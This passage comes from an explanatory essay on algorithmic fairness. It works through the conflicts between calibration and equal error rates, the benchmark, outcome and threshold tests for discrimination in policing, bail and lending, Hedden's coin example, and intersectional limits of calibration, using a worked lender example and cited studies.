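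The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a less drastic weakening of calibration, Base Rate Tracking, which requires only that the difference between the groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Nielsen and Stewart report that it conflicts with balance in the same cases as calibration does.

Fabian Beigang's *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023) instead reformulates equalized odds and predictive parity to compare members of the two groups who are matched on relevant characteristics. Matching our lender's applicants by risk would leave 700 people in each group, with 200 at 10% risk, 300 at 30% and 200 at 60%. The matched groups have the same base rate, so the theorems no longer apply. In both groups, the lender refuses 17% of good payers, misses 48% of defaulters and has a PPV of 60%.

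Matching by risk in effect turns both criteria into comparisons at equal risk. It also leaves out 300 of group A's applicants at the 60% level, and these applicants are why group A's good payers fare worse overall. Someone who objects to how often the lender refuses those good payers will probably say that the matched comparison hides the problem.

The criteria can also be applied at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with showing that a score can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. Our lender did this when it refused 441 people in group B to meet equalized odds. Its scores were still calibrated, but it treated equally risky people differently, and only 43% of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted, compared with 60% in group A.

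*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* considers people who respond to the decision rule, for example by taking more care to repay if that affects their chances of a loan. It shows that a designer can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. Chouldechova's formula implies that, apart from the loophole cases, an imperfect rule can do this only if people's responses make the groups' base rates equal. This may be the most attractive way to avoid the conflict, but the designer must know how each group will react.

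### A moral dilemma or a mistaken criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to resolve the conflict. They conclude that nearly any risk score can naturally be criticized as biased. Whether all of those criticisms are justified is a moral question that the theorems cannot settle.

Some people think that whichever fairness criterion a lender breaks, somebody has a legitimate complaint. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that designers should keep conflicting criteria because they express the values of different people, some of whom would go unrepresented if a criterion were dropped. They cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values can be incompatible without any of them being invalid. They recommend that designers decide how much inconsistency is acceptable and record the moral view behind each measure.

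This argument concludes that a model should reflect a view of fairness because people hold it, but some views may be mistaken. It also gives a lender little help in deciding whom to refuse.

Alternatively, one can conclude from the theorems that at least one criterion is not a requirement of fairness. If calibration and equalized odds were both strict requirements, almost no useful prediction could be fair, and many people would find that hard to believe. The proofs do not show which criterion to give up, so this argument needs independent support. Hedden provides some, using the coin example to argue that calibration within groups is the only common criterion that fairness might require. If so, there is no dilemma. Nielsen and Stewart are inclined to resist this argument because Hedden's predictor knows each coin's objective chance of landing heads, and nobody knows the equivalent chance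 for a defendant.

Both sides of this dispute treat the criteria as conditions that a model either meets or fails. Elzayn and Goldin think that unfairness comes in degrees, so a larger gap is usually worse. On that view, the criteria trade off against each other, as safety and cost do, and the lender has to decide how much each kind of gap matters. The weights in the identity don't determine that decision, because they reflect only how many people are affected and how the groups overlap. Someone who thinks that defaulters have no claim to a loan could judge the lender only by the imbalance among repayers. By that standard, the better information cut the unfairness from 0.021 to 0.013, although the total fell much less.

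If the criteria are used only as warning signs, as Narayanan and Hellman use them, the theorems create no moral conflict, but they make the signs harder to interpret. When base rates differ, an auditor who checks enough criteria will almost always find a gap, even if the lender has done nothing wrong. The auditor then needs to know whether the gap is larger than the difference in base rates alone would produce, or has some other cause.

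## What group averages reveal about the standard applied

An auditor who finds a gap between two groups usually wants to know whether the decision-maker held both to the same standard. This is easy to check for our lender because we know its threshold and every applicant's risk. A real lender may keep both secret, and a police officer deciding whether to search a car has no written threshold. The auditor then has to infer the standard from averages, such as each group's loan approval and repayment rates.

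### Benchmark tests and outcome tests

A benchmark test compares how often different groups receive a given decision, such as loan approval. This comparison can mislead because the groups may differ in risk or something else that legitimately affects the decision. An evaluator can instead compare applicants with the same income or credit history, but the result may still mislead if the lender considered anything relevant that the evaluator cannot see. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

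Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as a way around the problem. It compares how often decisions about each group succeed. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants. The test is especially popular in research on policing, where a search succeeds if officers find contraband such as drugs or weapons. Researchers call the share of successful searches the hit rate, and treat a lower hit rate for one group as a sign that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

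*The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) gives a simple example of how the outcome test can go wrong. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers can easily tell which drivers have the higher chance. The officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test suggests that the officers discriminate against Black drivers, although they apply the same threshold to everyone.

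The hit rates in this example reveal almost nothing about the threshold, because the officers could have set it anywhere between 1% and 50% and searched the same people. Economists call a person at the threshold marginal, and only the treatment of people near the threshold reveals where it is. A hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, many of whom may be far above it. Hit rates, default rates and error rates depend on a group's whole risk distribution, so they can differ between groups that face the same threshold. This is the problem of infra-marginality. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) points out that the outcome test can also miss real discrimination.

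Our lender applies the same threshold to both groups. But it approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, so a benchmark test suggests that it is stricter with group A. Among the people it approves, 78% of group A and 82.5% of group B repay, so an outcome test suggests that it is stricter with group B.

It might seem safe to trust the two tests when they agree. Simoiu and colleagues constructed a pair of cases, with hypothetical red and blue drivers, in which they agree and can still be wrong:

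| | Bias against red: red drivers | Bias against red: blue drivers | Bias against blue: red drivers | Bias against blue: blue drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search threshold | 30% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Search rate | 71% | 64% | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% | 39% | 44% |

Officers search red drivers more often in both cases and find contraband on them less often, so both tests indicate discrimination against red drivers. In the case where the officers are biased against blue drivers, the tests identify the wrong group.

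The tests fail there because the blue drivers' risks are about twice as spread out as the red drivers', although the two groups' average risks are nearly the same (34% and 35%). Blue drivers who are very likely to have contraband raise their group's hit rate, and those who are clearly innocent lower its search rate. Simoiu and colleagues think such differences in spread are ordinary. For example, if innocent members of a minority expect the police to mistreat them, they may look as nervous as people with something to hide, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

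### Why error rates have the same problem

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this criticism to the statistics people use to judge algorithms. A group's risk distribution and the threshold determine its false positive rate, its false negative rate and the share of flagged people who turn out positive. A higher false positive rate may therefore mean that the group faces a stricter threshold, or only that it has a higher base rate.

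They give the example of prosecutors who start charging people with minor drug offences, a policy that disproportionately affects Black people. If the new defendants have a low risk of violence, courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants then falls, because the courts detain as many harmless people as before but there are more harmless defendants. By this measure Black defendants are better off, though the policy has arguably hurt them.

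The same thing could happen to our lender. It refuses 200 of group A's 590 good payers, a false positive rate of 33.9%, and 80 of group B's 740, or 10.8%. Suppose an advertising campaign attracts 1,400 more applicants from group A, all with a 10% risk of default. The lender approves them, and 1,260 repay. Group A's false positive rate drops to 200 out of 1,850, the same as group B's, even though the lender treats each of the original applicants as it did before.

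A common explanation for a group's higher false positive rate is that the model has worse information about its members. Hardt and colleagues hope that equalized odds will give designers a reason to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel checked this explanation using their estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a random person who reoffends scores higher than a random person who does not. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the estimates were slightly more accurate for Black defendants even though their false positive rate was much higher.

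They then deliberately made the estimates for Black defendants less accurate by combining low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. With a detention threshold of 25%, this lowered the false positive rate, because more Black defendants ended up with scores near their group's average, which was below the threshold. The false positive rates for the two races matched once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. Which Black defendants a court detained would then depend mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

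This objection is strong against requiring equal false positive rates alone but weaker against full equalized odds. A court using such poor scores would also release many more of the Black defendants who reoffend, so the true positive rates would no longer be close.

### What equal error rates would require of the lender

To equalize its false positive rates, our lender has to treat some applicants differently from others at the same risk. The two simplest ways are to become more lenient with group A, as it did earlier to achieve equal opportunity, or stricter with group B:

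| | Now | More lenient with A | Stricter with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A refused at 60% risk | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Group B refused at 60% risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group A refused at 30% risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group B refused at 30% risk | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| False positive rate, A | 33.9% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| False positive rate, B | 10.8% | 10.8% | 33.9% |

The two changes harm different people. Suppose again that the lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default. The lender would lose about $68,000 by making 340 more loans to group A at 60% risk. It would forgo about $98,000 in profit by refusing 244 people in group B at 30% risk, about 171 of whom would have repaid. Someone who cares about good payers in group A would presumably prefer the lenient option, but equal false positive rates alone are not a reason to choose it.

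For full equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola calculate a minimum for how often the decisions must be wrong. If p is the base rate for everyone, the error rate is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in refusal rates / gap in base rates).

When our lender met equalized odds by refusing more people in group B, the gap in refusals was 5.9 points and the gap in base rates was 15 points. Since p is 33.5%, at least 20.3% of the decisions had to be wrong. The lender got 31.5% wrong, compared with 26.5% under its original rule. If it also had to refuse the same share of each group, the minimum would rise to 33.5%, which is the error rate of a lender that approves everyone.

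### When an error gap is evidence of a fault

Unequal error rates can still result from a bad model. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a finding by Buolamwini and Gebru that commercial image-analysis programs had difficulty identifying the gender of people with dark skin. A likely reason is that the datasets commonly used for facial analysis contained few dark-skinned faces.

Infra-marginality is a poor excuse for unequal error rates when a program analyses photographs of people. A photograph usually contains enough information for a good program to get the answer right, whatever the person's skin colour, so more errors for one group suggest that the designers could have done better. Loan defaults are harder to predict. Even the best possible lender will refuse some people who would have repaid, and will do so more often in a group with more high-risk members.

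Most models fall in between, because their designers could reduce some of the uncertainty. Suppose our lender has the better information from the previous section, which splits the 60% risk level into halves at 30% and 90%. It keeps its 50% threshold and refuses only the riskier half. The false positive rates fall to 4.2% in group A and 1.4% in group B. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 3, although group A's rate is still three times group B's. The threshold was not the problem, but an auditor who ignored the original gap might not have asked whether the lender could get better information.

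Better information does not always reduce both kinds of error. Here the lender also approves more people who default, 185 in group A instead of 110. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that lowering false positives need not raise false negatives. This is plausible when a model ignores useful information or fits one group badly, because its designers can then choose a rule that reduces both kinds of error. A lender that already makes the best use of its information cannot reduce both.

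An auditor who finds an error gap therefore has reason to examine the model's data and accuracy in each group, but not enough evidence to infer a double standard. People who think good payers in both groups have an equal claim to a loan may still object to the gap. The methods below do not address that objection, because they test only whether the thresholds differ.

### Estimating the threshold

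Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the thresholds and the risk distributions together. Their model treats a traffic stop as three steps:

1. The officer sees a driver whose chance of carrying contraband is p. The model draws p from a distribution for drivers of that race whom that police department stops.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the department's threshold for that race.
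3. If there is a search, the officer finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then the share of drivers with p above t, and the hit rate is the average of p among those drivers. A lower t for one race counts as discrimination. An evaluator does not need to list everything the officer noticed, because the distribution of p already reflects it.

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average of p, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that its average and spread each combine one effect for race and one for department. These assumptions reduce the number of unknowns to 606. The model also pools evidence across departments, which helps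 where a department made few stops of a particular group.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014:

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

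The older benchmark and outcome tests both indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments, gave contradictory results in 42, and both indicated discrimination against white drivers in one. The threshold test was more consistent, finding lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department.

In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and the hit rate was higher for Black drivers (16%, compared with 13%). The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test, however, estimates that officers searched Black drivers when their risk of carrying contraband exceeded 6%, and white drivers when it exceeded 9%. According to the model, the share of drivers with a risk above 20% was about four times as high among Black drivers, and these obvious cases raised their hit rate. There is some independent support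 for this, since searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and such searches succeed about half the time.

Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to know which test is right about Raleigh. They prefer the threshold test partly because bias against white drivers would conflict with earlier research. That is reasonable as a judgment about Raleigh, but it cannot also count as evidence that the threshold test works.

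The lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers persisted when the researchers analysed stops separately by year, time of day, age and gender. They also persisted in simulated data where officers' thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. When the researchers tried to exclude searches that legally require less evidence, such as searches of people on probation, the estimated thresholds rose to 40% for white, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for Black drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the estimated thresholds differed little, as they should.

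The records lack important information about what officers suspected. If officers reasonably search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and suspect such crimes more often when they stop Black drivers, the test could wrongly indicate racial discrimination. The same error could occur if a department sets a lower search threshold in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The results also depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, because many combinations of distribution and threshold fit the same search and hit rates. The fitted model reproduced the observed rates closely, but a model with different assumptions might do so too.

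### Looking only at the margin

Researchers can also look only at people near the threshold when a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar Black defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 commit a crime, and the lenient judge releases 700, of whom 120 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 defendants account for the extra 30 crimes, so these marginal defendants have a risk of about 30%. If the same calculation gave 40% for white defendants, the judges would seem to tolerate more risk from them.

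In 2018, Arnold and colleagues used the assignment of judges in this way to study bail decisions. The method requires many decision-makers who differ in leniency, and records of which one handled each case. It does not work for a lender that uses the same model and threshold for everybody.

Outcome tests may fail even when researchers have perfect knowledge of marginal cases. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that this can happen if judges consider something that varies between defendants and that researchers cannot observe. The test can then indicate bias against one group when the judge is biased against the other.

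Suppose a judge detains parents of young children only if their risk is above 40%, and other defendants if it is above 20%. The judge ignores race, and the same number of Black and white defendants have young children. Many Black defendants have risks close to 40% and few have risks close to 20%, while the reverse is true of white defendants. The marginal Black defendants will then be mostly parents of young children, with risks around 40%, and the marginal white defendants will mostly be people without young children, with risks around 20%. A researcher who doesn't know who has young children would conclude that the judge favours Black defendants. This is another form of infra-marginality, because each group's average now combines defendants at two different thresholds.

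Canay and colleagues show that the test works if a judge's cut-off depends only on things researchers can observe. Whether this is realistic depends on the setting. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* shows that, even without this assumption, a failed test can show that a judge does not rank defendants by an accurate prediction of the outcome the law tells judges to consider. The judge in the example fails this standard. That would matter if the law allowed judges to consider only risk, but it would still not show that the judge treats the races differently.

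Average profits can also reveal the standard applied at the margin when a lender sets a different interest rate for each borrower. If the lender charges riskier borrowers just enough to cover the extra risk, every loan has the same expected return. The average profit from a group then equals the profit from its marginal member, whatever the group's risk distribution. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 79,251 loans from an American online lending platform. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have received relatively cheap loans for their level of risk.

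The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, which could reintroduce infra-marginality. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so the platform's targets should have made loans to them more profitable. Coots and colleagues trace the differences partly to errors in estimating risk. They had to infer each borrower's race and gender, largely from names. The comparison covers only people who received loans, so it cannot show whether the platform was also lenient in deciding whom to refuse.

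### Requiring both tests to agree

The pair of cases with red and blue drivers showed that benchmark and outcome tests can both be wrong. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) prove that this cannot happen under a fairly common assumption. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group of loan applicants only if the lender approves them less often and those it approves repay more often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

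The assumption, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that one group's share of the people at each level of risk either always rises or always falls as risk increases. It holds for our lender, where Group A makes up 29% of applicants at 10% risk, 50% at 30% and 71% at 60%.

The proof is short. Suppose the lender is no stricter with group A than with group B.

- If group A's applicants are generally more likely to repay, the assumption implies that the lender approves at least as large a share of them. The benchmark test then cannot indicate discrimination against group A.
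- If they are generally less likely to repay, the assumption implies that those it approves repay no more often than group B's. The outcome test then cannot indicate discrimination against group A.

At least one test therefore indicates no discrimination against group A. So if both tests indicate discrimination against group A, the lender must be stricter with that group.

Three versions of our lender show how this works. All of them refuse applicants in group A whose risk is above 50%, but they treat group B differently:

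| Rule for group B | Approved: A | Approved: B | Repaid: A | Repaid: B | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above 50% | 50% | 80% | 78% | 82.5% | Inconclusive |
| Refuse nobody | 50% | 100% | 78% | 74% | Bias against A |
| Refuse above 20% | 50% | 50% | 78% | 90% | Inconclusive |

The test correctly finds no discrimination when the thresholds are equal, and it detects that the lender is stricter with group A when the lender refuses nobody in group B. But it misses real discrimination when the lender refuses everyone in group B above 20% risk. Group B's applicants are safer on average, so the lender has to be extremely strict with them before it approves a smaller share of them than of group A. In Gaebler and Goel's simulations, the test is also inconclusive more often when base rates are further apart.

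The assumption can fail when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel give the example of a lender that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The lender approves 50% of a red group and 38% of a blue group. Among approved borrowers, 62% of the red group and 67% of the blue group repay. The robust test wrongly indicates discrimination against the blue group.

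This also explains the two cases with red and blue drivers. The assumption holds when the officers are biased against red drivers and fails when they are biased against blue ones. The search and hit rates are identical in both cases, so an evaluator who has only those rates cannot tell whether the assumption holds. The robust test still requires some knowledge of the risk distributions, but much less than the threshold test does.

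Gaebler and Goel checked whether the assumption is realistic by estimating risk distributions for loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by the police and law school applicants. The assumption held approximately in all four settings. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test gave a conclusive result, it was nearly always right, whereas the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group the decision-maker favoured.

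Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in deciding whom to search, and that 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people. They could not check the assumption for these stops, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search, so they rely on the fact that it holds approximately in similar data on pedestrians.

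Like the other tests, this one detects different thresholds whatever their cause, whether an officer is prejudiced or a bank unknowingly underestimates how reliable one group is. It shows the direction of the difference but not its size. An evaluator with good data on individuals may do better to estimate risk directly and compare people at equal risk.

### A double standard that outcome tests can miss

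A decision-maker can apply one threshold to everybody and still use group membership in a way the rules forbid. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, found a possible example at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each paper without knowing who wrote it, and an area chair then decides the borderline cases. Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, area chairs were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a paper with no author from a top-25 institution than a paper with the same scores and at least one such author.

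The conference publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the researchers, unlike a lender, could follow both. If area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, both their accepted and their rejected papers should later do better than other authors' papers that received the same decision. The researchers ran 27 tests on prestige, country and gender, using measures such as citations and where rejected papers eventually appeared. None gave reliable evidence of a higher standard.

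But the gap in acceptances was 3.4 points for papers whose authors had already posted a public version online, and only 0.2 points for other papers. Area chairs may have learned the authors' identities and used their institutions as a clue to quality. If the clue is accurate, marginal papers from both groups will be equally good, and an outcome test will show no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that anonymous review exists to prevent the use of this clue, even when it makes predictions more accurate. They also accept that citations and publication venues are imperfect measures of quality and may also favour prestigious authors.

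### Whether people accept unequal performance

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked people how they judge a model when the groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, called Race A and Race B. They told participants how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, and how much data there was for each. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants then rated three possible final models from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

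| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

The survey's 28 questions combined seven versions of the accuracy information with four versions of the data information. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final model that was equally accurate for both races. With no information about the separate models, participants gave the highest rating to equal accuracy at the higher level. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the model that kept the difference. Its lead over the model that averaged the two accuracies was statistically significant, but its lead over the model that brought both races up to the higher level was less certain.

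The amount of data also mattered. The three ratings did not differ significantly when the race with more data had the more accurate model, but participants more clearly preferred to keep the difference when that race had the less accurate model. They seem to have been more willing to accept a difference that a shortage of data could not explain.

Participants tended to prefer a model with 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B to one with 88% for both, which is odd because the second model is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original accuracies as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a hospital could achieve 88% for both, in which case their ratings partly reflected how believable they found each model.

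The study used accuracy because base rates are easy to misread. If few people in a group have cancer, a model that always predicts "no cancer" will be highly accurate. But accuracy is a poor substitute for risk here, because participants did not know how risk was distributed within either race or whether the hospital applied the same threshold to both. A difference in accuracy could come from different base rates, a cancer that is harder to detect in one group, or a badly trained model. So we cannot tell from their ratings whether participants would accept unequal error rates if the hospital treated patients at equal risk alike.

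The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers recruited through an MIT department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish. The researchers excluded others who answered too quickly or inconsistently, which left 85. Most of these rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale, so patients at such a hospital might well judge the models differently.

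## Whether an equal score means equal risk in every group

To identify people at equal risk, evaluators usually look for people with equal scores. Calibration within groups seems to justify this shortcut, because it apparently lets a lender read a score the same way for everyone. Many writers also treat calibration as a requirement of fairness, and some think it is the only statistical requirement.

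### The coin example

The main argument for singling out calibration is Hedden's example of the labelled coins. In the full version, from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses each coin's label as the score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads.

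| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (share landing heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
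| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and no algorithm could be expected to predict better. Yet each of the last ten rows shows it violating a proposed condition of fairness, including the equal predictive value that Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS. Calibration is the only criterion on Hedden's list that it satisfies. The base rates are equal, so they don't explain the violations. The results differ between the rooms because the coins in room A are mostly easy to predict, while those in room B are all close calls.

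The example shows that a fair algorithm can violate the ten criteria, so none of them is necessary for fairness. Hedden accepts that violating one may still be evidence of unfairness. The example doesn't directly support calibration either, because an algorithm that assigns every coin its true chance is always calibrated. Hedden argues for calibration separately, on the grounds that without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, and using the score would seem to treat people differently because of their group.

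In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) gives a reply developed with three colleagues, accepting that Hedden's algorithm is fair but arguing that the example doesn't apply to predictions based on other people, for which the ten criteria may still be necessary. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't watch one applicant take out the same loan a thousand times, so it has to rely on other people's records.

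Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which the algorithm predicts any human behaviour and each person's score is their actual probability of that behaviour. If people enter the two rooms at random, the algorithm can violate the same ten criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. This version still assumes that each person has such a probability and that the algorithm's scores match it. Random rooms also differ from race and sex, which, as Hedden acknowledges, influence people's features and behaviour. Hertweck's reply therefore limits what the example can prove about lending, but it gives no positive reason to think that a fair lender must have equal error rates.

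### Cases where calibration does and doesn't matter

Loi and Heitz (2021) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They adopt a definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, discrimination in this sense means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that leaves members of that group worse off than others or comes from hostility or contempt.

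In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that gives each film a score, which they take to be their chance of enjoying it. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0. The expected value of watching is therefore 2p − 1, where p is the true chance of enjoyment, so they should watch whenever p is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Suppose men enjoy only 40% of the films with a score of 80%. Watching such a film is worth 0.6 to Ann on average and −0.2 to Bob. Loi and Heitz conclude that the recommender discriminates against men.

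Equal error rates would not solve the problem. The recommender could mislead men and women equally often, but recommend films that the women had a 40% chance of enjoying and the men only a 10% chance. Each mistake would then leave a woman worse off by 0.2 on average and a man by 0.8.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge labels defendants high or low risk and detains those labelled high. The labels have equal error rates for men and women but are not calibrated. The only harm to defendants they count is detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Because this happens to the same share of men and women who would not have reoffended, they say that neither sex is worse off and that the judge does not discriminate.

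This second conclusion depends on whom we average over. Suppose the judge detains 20% of harmless defendants of each sex, and 80% of the women but 60% of the men are harmless. This harms 16% of all female defendants and 12% of all male defendants. Loi and Heitz accept that other ways of measuring harm may lead to other requirements. Their first case is more convincing, because Ann and Bob use the number itself to make their own choices, while a defendant is affected only by the judge's decision.

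### Coarse scores and redlining

A calibrated score can still ignore most of the information relevant to an applicant's risk. Suppose a lender looks only at whether applicants live in the East or the West of a city, and 60% of applicants of each race default in the East and 20% in the West.Assigning applicants a risk of 60% or 20% by location would be calibrated for each race, even though it ignores every other difference between them.

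| | Minority: East | Minority: West | White: East | White: West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Would default | 480 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Score | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

The scores are calibrated for both races, and everyone faces the same 50% threshold. The lender refuses 80% of minority applicants and 20% of white applicants.

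Suppose that credit files would divide the East's applicants of each race into two halves, one with a 30% risk of default and the other with a 90% risk. Everyone in the West is below the threshold with or without the files. A lender that read the files would refuse 400 minority applicants instead of 800, and only 40 of those refused would have repaid, instead of 320. Its scores would also be calibrated for both races. Calibration by race therefore cannot distinguish the careful lender from one that practises redlining, and a lender that wanted to avoid minority customers could use the coarse score to do so.

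Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, describes an even coarser score, which gives everyone their group's base rate. Our original lender would then score everyone in group A at 41% and everyone in group B at 26%. The scores would be calibrated within both groups, but a threshold of 35% would exclude all of group A, including the 590 people who would repay. Stewart notes that a harmless person in a group with a high base rate might have grounds to complain about such a score.

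Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. An algorithm might also have to ignore group membership and proxies for it, such as neighbourhood. But these two requirements can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, and we know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated score then has to use the room. In that case, Hedden would be inclined to give up the rule against using group membership. The lender in the East has a better option because it can read the credit files.

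### One person in many groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, thinks that even the usual argument for calibration is mistaken. Its defenders, and some of its critics, say that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing" whatever a person's group. Hu's objection has four steps:

1. A judge or lender wants to know what a score means for the particular person in front of them.
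2. That person belongs to many groups, defined by race, sex, age and much else. Among people with the same score, the share who turn out positive may differ from one of these groups to another.
3. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group.
4. So calibration by race settles what an imperfect score means for a person only if race is the right group to use for that person, and defenders of calibration do not argue that it is.

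The third step is true because a group can have just one member. Either 0% or 100% of such a group turns out positive, so a calibrated score must be 0% or 100% to match that person's outcome. Stewart proves that allowing some error barely relaxes this requirement. If a score may be off by at most 5 percentage points in any group, it must be at least 95% for every person who turns out positive and at most 5% for everyone else.

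A defender might reply that this asks too much, since nobody can identify a group such as "people with a score of 60% who will repay" in advance. But ordinary groups are enough to cause trouble. Suppose a lender gives 400 applicants a score of 60% and refuses them all, and that the following numbers would default:

| Would default | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
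| White | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Both races | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 240 of 400 |

The score is calibrated for each race and for each sex, so an auditor who checked race and sex separately would find nothing wrong. Yet only 40% of the Black women and 40% of the white men would default, so the lender should approve both groups by its own standard if it has no other information.

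Stewart recounts a court case that raised a similar problem, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to explain intersectionality. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five of them sued. The court said they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964.

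Auditors can check the four combinations instead, and a score that is calibrated for each combination is also calibrated for each race and each sex. But people differ in more than race and sex. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 out of 10:

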